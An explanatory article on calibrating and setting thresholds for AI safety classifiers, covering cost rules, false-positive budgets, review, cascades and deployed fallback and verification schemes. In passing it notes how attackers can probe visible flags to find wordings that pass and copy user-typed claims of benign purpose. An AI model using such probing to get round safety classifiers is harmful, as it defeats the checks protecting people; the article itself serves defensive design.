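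A few hundred labels can correct the scores of flagged requests fairly well, but they can't show how many harmful requests the system lets through. Suppose 980,000 of the day's million requests fall in the lowest score range and people label 500 of them. Each labeled request then represents 1,960, so a single harmful one in the sample would suggest almost 2,000 in that range, about twice as many as the whole service receives in the example. If the sample contains none, the true number could still be as high as about 5,900, at the 95% confidence level.

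## Setting the threshold and choosing the action

An operator with calibrated scores knows how likely each request is to be harmful, but must still decide what likelihood justifies a refusal. The operator can weigh the damage from answering a harmful request against the damage from refusing a harmless one, or set a limit on the number of harmless requests refused.

### Setting the threshold by cost

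Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (flagging a harmless request) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (letting a harmful one through). Correct decisions cost nothing. If a request is harmful with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

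If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. At exactly that probability, both choices have the same expected loss, because 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99. The general rule, from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to estimate the probability of each class and then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8.

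The operator needs to know only how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. One way to estimate this ratio is to ask how many harmless requests the company would refuse in order to stop one harmful request. The formula also gives the ratio implied by an existing threshold. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and few operators would accept that ratio for requests for help with a weapon.

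The ratio can differ between requests. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that each case can then have its own threshold. A service might decide that missing an insult is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and that missing a request about nerve agents is 9,999 times as bad. The thresholds would then be 0.2 for insults and 0.0001 for requests about nerve agents.

### Two thresholds for the same traffic

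In the running example, a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. The table compares the threshold used so far with a higher one. Losses are measured in false alarms, and a miss counts as 99.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious requests flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
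| All requests flagged | 10,890 | 1,699 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41% |
| Malicious requests missed | 100 | 300 |
| Total cost | 19,890 | 30,699 |

The lower threshold is better, although about eleven of every twelve of its flags are false alarms. Lowering the threshold flags another 9,191 requests, of which 200 (2.2%) are malicious. That share is above the 1% at which flagging becomes worthwhile. If a miss were less than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher threshold would be better.

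Precision over all flagged requests can therefore mislead an operator who is choosing a threshold. The choice should depend on the share of requests near the threshold that are malicious, which in this example is much lower than the overall precision.

### When the scores are wrong

Suppose the same traffic consists of four groups, and a guard ranks them correctly but overestimates the odds of harm tenfold.

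| Requests | Malicious among them | Calibrated score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,699 | 700 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 9,191 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 0.0012 | 0.012 |
| 939,110 | 40 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |

With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.01 flags the first two groups, which include 9,990 harmless requests. With the overconfident scores, it also flags the third group, which adds 49,940 false alarms and catches only 60 more malicious requests. The total loss rises from 19,890 to 63,890. If the scores were calibrated for a test set that was half harmful and not corrected for prevalence, even the last group would score about 0.04 and the system would flag every request.

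Overconfidence can also cause misses when scores are too extreme in both directions. If every log-odds value were three times its correct value, the second group's score would fall from 0.022 to about 0.00001. The system would then pass that group and miss 200 more malicious requests.

*To do or not to do* (2021) therefore requires calibrated probabilities for the cost rule. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee error rates when the probabilities are overconfident.

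A calibrated score is enough for the cost rule, even if it isn't the best possible estimate for each request. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the rule gives the lowest expected loss when the operator has only that score to go on. For one fixed decision, the score has to be accurate only at the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the order of the scores is enough everywhere else. Calibration over the whole range becomes useful when prevalence or costs change, because it lets the operator calculate the new threshold.

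An operator without calibrated scores can try many thresholds on a sample of labelled requests and keep the one with the lowest total loss. The sample needs enough harmful requests, weighted to match their share of live traffic. If the losses assigned to the outcomes change, the operator has to repeat the search.

### Setting the threshold by a false-positive budget

An operator who can't quantify the harm from missing a harmful request can instead limit the share of harmless requests that the system flags. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator scores 100,000 recent harmless requests and sets the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. This method doesn't need calibrated scores, but the sample must resemble future traffic. The scores must also rank harmful requests above harmless ones well, because that determines how many harmful requests score above the threshold.

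The sample also has to be large. With 100,000 requests, the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 10,000 requests, the threshold would be the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.17%.

Harmful requests in the sample raise the threshold because they tend to have high scores. In the running example, a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless requests flags 1,699 requests in total. An operator who instead set the threshold to flag 0.1% of all the unlabelled traffic would flag only 1,000, and would catch fewer malicious requests than the budget allows. With a budget of 1%, the difference is small (10,000 flagged requests instead of 10,890). The operator can solve the problem by labelling the highest-scoring requests and removing the harmful ones from the sample.

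Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on its first such system. An early prototype put blocking attacks first and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would be 440,000 requests a day in the running example. With improved methods, classifiers for the same subjects refused about 1.74%. For a version that covered only chemical weapons, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for requests and one for answers. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits:

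- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than without classifiers on WildChat conversations with several user messages
- at most 5% false positives on WildChat conversations with one user message
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench's harmless prompts

This version added refusals on 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations. That is only about 19 refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

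A threshold chosen to meet a false-alarm budget no longer meets it when the traffic stops resembling the sample. Suppose a security company joins the service and sends 5% of the service's harmless requests, and the system flags 4% of those. At the higher threshold, false alarms would rise from 999 to about 2,950 a day, three times the budget, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed.

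Public data can also be a poor substitute for live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for three systems so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. Fewer refusals were good for users, but a lower threshold would still have kept the rate within 0.1% and might have caught more harmful requests.

A system can also stay within its budget but miss most harmful requests. If it ranks requests poorly, it might flag 0.1% of harmless requests and only 5% of harmful ones. If most scores are exactly zero or one, as with some reasoning guards, there may be no threshold that meets the budget.

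An operator can use each method to check the other. In the running example, choosing a budget of 0.1% over one of 1% implicitly treats a miss as less than 45 times as bad as a false alarm. If that ratio seems too low for the harm in question, the budget is too small.

### Actions between answering and refusing

Limited answers, fallback to a weaker model and human review lie between a full answer and a refusal. Each action has one loss if the sender is harmless and another if the sender is malicious. The losses in this table are invented and are again measured in units of one wrong refusal.

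| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if malicious | Cheapest when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 99 | below 0.1% |
| Limited answer | 0.05 | 49 | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Fallback | 0.2 | 19 | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| Human review | 0.6 | 3 | 2.4% to 12% |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | above 12% |

Review costs something even for a harmless request, because the company pays the reviewer and the user has to wait. It costs 3 for a malicious request because reviewers make mistakes. To find the threshold between two neighbouring actions, the operator divides the extra cost of the stricter action for a harmless request by its saving for a malicious one:

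odds at the threshold = extra cost if harmless / saving if malicious

Moving from fallback to review adds 0.4 to the loss if the request is harmless and reduces it by 16 if the request is malicious. The two actions have equal expected loss when the odds that the request is malicious are 0.4 / 16 = 0.025, a probability of 2.4%.

The threshold for refusal depends on which other actions are available. It was 1% when the only alternative was a full answer. With all five actions it is about 12%, because below that point the less drastic actions already remove most of the risk.

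Under the table, the system would refuse the first of the four groups of requests above, send the second to fallback, limit its answers to the third and answer the fourth in full. The total cost would be about 16,000 instead of 19,890, and the system would refuse 999 harmless requests instead of 9,990. None of the four groups falls in the range for human review, but some requests would in real traffic with finer scores.

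An operator who uses several thresholds needs scores that are accurate at each one. The lowest threshold here is 0.1%, and checking probabilities that small would take many thousands of labelled requests. It may be more practical to set the lowest threshold by deciding what share of requests it should affect, for instance by giving limited answers to the 5% of requests with the highest scores below the next threshold.

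Review capacity is also fixed. If 2,000 requests a day fall in the range for review and the team can read 500, the operator should send the team the 500 for which review reduces expected loss the most and use the next-best action for the rest.

### How much human review helps

Hu used Safety-Flag, the balanced benchmark of harmful and benign items, to measure the effect of review. For each model, Hu sorted the items by the model's confidence in its verdict, set aside those with the lowest confidence as if for human review, and measured the error rate on the rest.

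| Model | Error with no review | Error on the rest after reviewing 20% | Error on the rest after reviewing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, most of the benefit of review comes from the first items reviewed. The model gets 136 of 1,000 items wrong. The 200 items with the lowest confidence contain about 78 of these errors, the next 300 about 36, and the remaining 500 about 22. A reviewer would find an error in about two of every five items in the first group, but in only about one of eight in the second.

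OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but gained the least from review. Even in the half of its verdicts where it was more confident, one in four was wrong. Review works well only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and temperature scaling can't change whether it is. The choice of confidence measure does matter, since for all six models token probabilities picked out errors better than stated confidence, although they were less well calibrated.

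These results don't transfer directly to live traffic. If a service receives a million requests a day, people can't review half of them. Hu also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the items sent for review have scores near 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a request with a score of 0.03 may deserve review, even though its estimated chance of being harmless is 97%.

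### Which model is cheapest

The cheapest model also depends on prevalence. Hu compares the models with this formula, where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost per request = (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

At a prevalence of 50%, with misses and false positives weighted equally, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest expected loss. At 1%, OLMo has the lowest loss at all three values of λ that Hu tried (1, 5 and 10), because it flags few benign items and its high miss rate adds little to the loss when harmful items are rare. Gemma has the lowest loss only at a prevalence of 50% with a λ of 10.

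However, Hu's comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has an expected loss of prevalence × λ per request. At a prevalence of 1% and a λ of 10, that is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for OLMo. By this formula, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than OLMo in all five combinations of prevalence and λ for which Hu's comparison favours OLMo. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1% and a λ of 99, the expected losses are 0.099 for flagging nothing, 0.15 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B.

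At their default thresholds and with the benchmark's error rates, none of these models would therefore be worth using as the only check on such a service. Ordinary harmless requests are probably easier to classify than those in the benchmark, and a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. A fair comparison would require first finding the threshold for each model that minimizes the expected loss from errors on the service's own traffic.

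### Learning when to escalate

An operator can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of relying on the first model's confidence alone. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model judges an item and answers with one of four numbers, meaning no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear policy. A simple regression then estimates the probability that this verdict is correct. Its inputs are the token probabilities of the answer, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose one of the two inconclusive answers. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person.

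Bachar and colleagues also suggest acting on the inconclusive answers, by sending items with too little evidence to senior reviewers and using unclear cases to improve the policy. Removing any of the three kinds of input made the system worse, and for most models the token probabilities mattered most. The researchers also tried having the model reason before its verdict, but dropped this because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration.

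They tested the method on about 900 verdicts on OpenAI's moderation data, 150 of them wrong. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the best simple rule escalated items when the two most likely answers had similar probabilities. It sent 331 items to review at a reported cost of $132, compared with 148 items and $38 for the regression.

That saving is probably overstated. The researchers' cost formula adds a cost for every error the system misses and subtracts the same amount for every error it catches, which counts part of the benefit twice. Always trusting the model costs $127 in their results, or about $0.85 per error. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, or about $0.54. The published figures imply that about 50 errors remained after the 148 reviews. Counting each remaining error and each review once gives a total of about $123, only slightly less than the $127 with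 no review. The simple rule would cost about $220.

The regression is therefore much better than the simple rule at choosing what to review, but review is hardly worthwhile at these costs. By the cost rule, a review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile only when the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, as it might for a serious harm, review would be worthwhile whenever the verdict was more than 1% likely to be wrong.

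The method also worked less consistently on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. It lowered the reported cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22 but did not lower it for Qwen3-14B. The researchers list two limitations: the method needs labelled examples of the model's errors, and it assumes that every error costs the same.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

A stronger classifier can take the second look instead of a person. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design, called a cascade, to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. The first step of that method used little compute and quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

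The first threshold can be very low because a flag there leads only to another check. Suppose that check costs a thousandth as much as a wrong refusal, and the second stage makes no mistakes. If a miss still costs 99 times as much as a wrong refusal, the cost rule lowers the first threshold from 0.01 to about 0.00001.

The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, Constitutional Classifiers++, works as follows:

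1. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task. It reads the request and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two logits into a final score: final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.
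4. If the final score is above a second threshold, the system blocks the answer.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2.0, which is a probability of 0.88, and the classifier gives it −3.0. The final logit is 0.55 × 2.0 − 0.45 × 3.0 = −0.25, a probability of 0.44. The classifier's score roughly halves the probability, but the probe's score still affects the result. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two because the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so one can often correct the other's errors.

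The researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In the running example, the classifier would check 55,000 requests a day, and the system would refuse fewer than 1% of them. The paper compares this system with three others.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | Production traffic refused |
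|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small language model ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation. Using a probe removes most of that computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

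A cascade can't catch a harmful request that the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful requests and the second flags 90% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. The operator should therefore set the first threshold for high recall and the second for few false alarms. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of examples from internal testing. The operator has to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on escalated requests, which are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. If the second stage wrongly flags 2% of the roughly 55,000 harmless requests that reach it each day, the service refuses about 1,100 of them.

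How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from its original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 sample, with different classifiers. The drop is 32% from the 0.073% that the new paper reports for its version of the older design. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. The two rates would be nearly the same if few of the flagged queries were harmful, but the paper doesn't report how many were.

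## How deployed systems act on scores, and how a threshold is kept valid

A threshold that suits a service one month can be wrong the next, because the model, the classifier, the rules and the users all change. Anthropic and OpenAI each launched new checks on requests in 2026 and then revised them several times.

### Fable 5 and its fallbacks

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the safeguards too broad. Classifiers checked every request for offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost every request, knowing this would catch many harmless ones. It says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

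Such a broad classifier is easier to justify with fallback than with refusal. With the invented losses used earlier, fallback is better than a full answer if at least 1 request in 400 is harmful, while refusal is better than a full answer only if at least 1 in 100 is. A company that fears a biological weapon would assign a much higher loss to missing a harmful request, which lowers both limits and can justify flagging a whole subject.

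Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per request. Suppose every session has 20 requests and the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions. If one request is flagged in each of those sessions, the rate is 0.25% of requests. If every request in those sessions is flagged, as might happen to a biologist, the rate is 5%.

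The rate also depends on the tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. That is three times Anthropic's figure for sessions, but benchmark tasks aren't typical of everyday use.

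A single false alarm can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, after which the flagged message can trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. If a false alarm occurs on the second of 50 messages and the user doesn't notice the switch, the weaker model answers 49 of them, but a count of flagged requests would record only one error.

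### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models. At first it made the answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's apology and its reasons for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now calls this "the wrong tradeoff", and users can now see when a flagged request of this kind is switched to another model.

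An attacker who sees every flag can indeed send 20 versions of a request and learn which wordings pass. But users can't report false alarms they can't see, so the claim of very few false positives could rest only on the company's own tests. A researcher might also take a deliberately weakened answer as evidence that an idea doesn't work. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

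Charging for blocked requests is another way to discourage probing. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) stated that developers would not be charged for a request blocked before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such requests when the block concerned biology, distillation or frontier model development, which it describes as the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Cybersecurity blocks remained free, which implies that a larger share of harmless cybersecurity requests are still blocked. Harmless users whose requests are flagged by mistake also pay the charge, so it is easier to defend where mistakes are rare.

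### The August retraining

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to flag and what to allow, to describe harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

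In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. As a safety margin, Anthropic also kept sending some probably harmless requests to the weaker model, as it does in cybersecurity.

Raising the threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but it would have released requests in order of score, so a virology request with a lower score would have passed before a homework question with a higher one. Retraining can change that order, which justified several weeks of work.

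The 85% drop in biology fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests now pass. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 of these fallbacks a day and the new one causes 1,500. With the same invented losses, releasing the other 8,500 requests is worthwhile only if at most about 21 are harmful. Anthropic gives no recall figures for either version, so outsiders can't check whether the new classifier meets such a limit.

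### Different actions for different models

A request can be equally suspicious whichever model receives it, but a more capable model could do more damage by answering it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes different safeguards for two closely related models. The table also includes Fable, which Anthropic covers on a separate page.

| Subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
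|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier model development | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Distillation | Block | Block | Falls back to an Opus model |

Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's. Opus 5 therefore usually answers a toxicology question, whichever of these models the user selects. When Anthropic releases a stronger model, it has to decide again which requests that model may answer, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

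The cybersecurity rules also treat vulnerability scans differently depending on the form of the code. Opus 5 and 5.5 will scan source code, but a request to scan a compiled program may trigger a fallback. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the people who maintain a program usually have its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. If so, the rule treats having the source code as evidence of permission. This will wrongly count against malware analysts, who rarely have the source code.

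### Blocks and refusals in a developer's logs

Anthropic's programming interface (API) gives developers a stop reason with each Fable 5 answer to show why the model stopped writing. Bricken and colleagues note that the stop reason is "refusal" both when a classifier blocks the request and when the model itself declines. A second field can name the category of the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it may be empty.

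A developer who measures refusal probability can't always separate the model's own refusals from blocks by a classifier. If 30 of 100 requests return "refusal" and 18 of those name a classifier, the model itself declined at most 12.

Automatic fallback changes the count again, because the stop reason is then "refusal" only if every model in the chain declined or blocked the request. If Opus 4.8 answers 25 of the 30, the developer sees five refusals. A switch is easy to overlook when the block comes before any output, because the streamed answer then starts with the weaker model's text. A developer who records only the requested model will attribute Opus's answers to Fable. Bricken and colleagues recommend reading the usage record, which lists every model that handled the request.

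### How OpenAI rerouted requests

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, because it couldn't rule that capability out. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into three classes. Low-risk dual-use requests are mostly legitimate or educational. High-risk ones include complex exploits and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems.

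A monitor with two stages looked for the high-risk and harmful classes:

1. A fast classifier decided whether the content concerned cybersecurity at all. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content.
2. A reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, assigned the content to one of the classes.

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. On users' prompts, its recall was 77.8% and its precision 37.1%. On the model's answers, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%, so about three of every four flagged answers were in fact allowed. Ordinary traffic contains easier examples but far fewer harmful ones, so precision there could be higher or lower. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to get high recall, and lists false alarms as a risk because they can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

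The system rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the system might flag legitimate work, or even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", asked users to report mistakes, and let them verify their identity to regain access. It did not say how many users were wrongly flagged. Because the checks applied to whole accounts, a small share of total traffic could include everything one developer sent.

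At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a notice when a request was rerouted, so some users found out only by reading technical logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion thread, a paying user posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 had answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The thread also contains a complaint that the rerouting resumed after the user had verified their identity. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user accused OpenAI of "false triggers about cybersecurity". These individual complaints don't establish how often requests were rerouted by mistake.

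False alarms continued in April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post, collects reports of them from developers who were writing login code, debugging containers, preparing a machine-learning competition entry or tidying up a user interface.

### Counting an account's recent activity

OpenAI had planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. It still uses account-level checks, but has changed what a flag does. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes an additional automated check that delays an answer and may withhold it. The check can be triggered by a suspicious request or by a high volume of recent requests that the system classifies as risky.

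When an account's recent volume triggers the check, it may run on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including harmless ones such as requests about cooking. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, can also affect ChatGPT. The check is temporary, but new risky activity can extend it. A user who doesn't want to wait can choose GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this check.

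According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose API traffic exceeds certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the models concerned. If the organisation attaches a separate safety identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can instead suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, one user could cause all the organisation's other users to lose access.

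Counting an account's flags gives the operator evidence that the text of a single request lacks. In an invented example, a million accounts each send 100 requests. Ordinary users trigger the classifier at random on 1% of their requests, while security professionals and attackers trigger it on 30%.

| Group | Accounts | Average flags per account | Accounts with at least 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
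| Ordinary users | 989,900 | 1 | Almost certainly none |
| Security professionals | 10,000 | 30 | Nearly all |
| Attackers | 100 | 30 | Nearly all |

About 1 in 100 accounts that reach a limit of ten flags belongs to an attacker, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all accounts. A higher limit would barely increase that share, because the attackers and legitimate users who remain send similar requests. Real false alarms aren't random. A developer who writes login code all day may trigger the classifier repeatedly, and each new flag is then very weak evidence of malice.

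### What verification adds

Verification can separate groups that send similar requests, because it uses evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified people and companies access for work such as testing a client's defences or analysing malware. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. It says it also considers "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list them.

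Suppose 60% of the security professionals in the example verify their identity, and 5 of the 100 attackers also manage to.

| Accounts with at least 10 flags | Security professionals | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Verified | 6,000 | 5 | 0.08% |
| Not verified | 4,000 | 95 | 2.3% |

The operator can now justify a much higher threshold for verified accounts, but it should keep the checks because a few attackers will pass verification. OpenAI lists this as a remaining risk, along with errors by its identity-checking company and banned users who return under new names. It continues to monitor verified accounts and can withdraw their access. Under its later rules, each approval applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. For example, a customer approved for its Daybreak Blue programme needs a separate approval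 for the more specialised Daybreak Red.

Claims that users type remain easy to fake. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* advises developers to add a file to their project saying that the work "has no offensive security purpose", but an attacker can copy that statement.

### Privacy and unequal access

Account histories and identity checks require companies to collect more information about their users. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it does this because some attacks spread over many requests and stored data helps it find false positives. It promises not to train new Claude models on the data, to log every time an employee reads it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

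These limits reduce the harm from keeping the data, but they don't help a law firm or hospital that can't let another company store its documents. Such a customer may have to use a different model. OpenAI offers some organisations an arrangement without data retention, under which it also acts on individual requests. This suggests that a company can partly protect customers' privacy if it accepts stricter checks on each message.

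Verification also favours people who belong to an organisation. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations, and OpenAI limits its biology programme to researchers at approved ones, which leaves out independent researchers. In the example, once many security professionals verify themselves, the share of attackers in the unverified group rises from 1.0% to 2.3%, so the professionals still in that group look more suspicious even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

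The companies' best answer is to require fewer people to verify themselves. OpenAI lets individuals apply for its cybersecurity programme and says it wants very few users to need the programme. Anthropic's new biology classifier helped patients and students without identity checks. With fallback, unverified users also usually get some answer. None of this helps an independent virologist whose work needs the stronger model. A company that relies on verification should count how many applicants it rejects or never answers.

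### What to test after a change

Whenever operators change part of the system, they should expect to repeat some of the original tests, and which ones depends on the part that changed.

| Change | Likely problem | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New main model | Its answers can do more or less harm, and any score taken from the model itself may shift | The choice of action, plus calibration if the score comes from the model |
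| New classifier or prompt template | A score of 0.8 no longer means the same thing | Calibration and the threshold |
| New policy | Some of the old labels are wrong | Labelling, then calibration and the threshold |
| New product, country or large customer | Prevalence and the false-positive rate change | Both rates, on a fresh sample of traffic |

A policy change is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. OpenAI's experts labelled the results of its GPT-5.3-Codex safeguard tests under an earlier version of the policy. An operator who reuses such labels after a revision partly measures agreement with the old rules.

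A fixed set of labelled requests is the quickest test. Suppose the set contains 500 harmful requests, of which the old classifier flags 450 and the new one flags 435. Each recall has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the drop from 90% to 87% could look like chance. Comparing the classifiers request by request is more informative. Suppose the new one misses 20 requests that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the drop is very probably real.

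The operator should next run the new classifier on live traffic without letting it act. Only the requests on which the two classifiers disagree affect the comparison, so people need to label only those. Suppose the new classifier stops flagging 3,000 requests a day and starts flagging 1,110 others. People label 300 from each group and find 3 harmful requests among those it dropped and 6 among those it added. That suggests the new classifier would miss about 30 harmful requests a day that the old one caught, catch about 22 that the old one missed, and raise around 1,900 fewer false alarms. The estimate of 30 is rough, because finding 3 in a sample of 300 is consistent with anything from 6 to 88 such misses a day, so the operator may want more labels from that group before switching.

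The provider of a hosted moderation service can replace the model behind it without notice, so a customer should run the fixed set every week. Each log entry should include the score, the threshold, the versions of the classifier and policy, and the language model that generated the response. Otherwise the operator may be unable to tell later which change caused a problem.

### Checking language, product and conversation length

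A threshold can meet its overall false-positive target even if the system wrongly flags one group's requests far more often than another's. Suppose 90% of harmless requests are in English, and the system flags 0.6% of those and 4.6% of the rest. The overall rate is exactly 1%, but a harmless request in another language is almost eight times as likely to be flagged as one in English. The operator should calculate the false-positive rate separately for each language and product. The operator should also check recall this way, but harmful requests in a less common language may be so few that the operator has to translate or write test cases.

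Long conversations also give the system more chances to make a mistake. If every harmless request has an independent 1% chance of triggering a flag, the share of harmless conversations with at least one flag grows like this:

| Requests in the conversation | Conversations with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |

Real flags tend to cluster in the same conversations, which lowers these shares. But a programming agent may send hundreds of requests for one task, and switching to a weaker model partway through can spoil the rest of the work. For such products, the operator should limit both the share of requests and the share of tasks that the system interrupts.

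### Watching the distribution of scores

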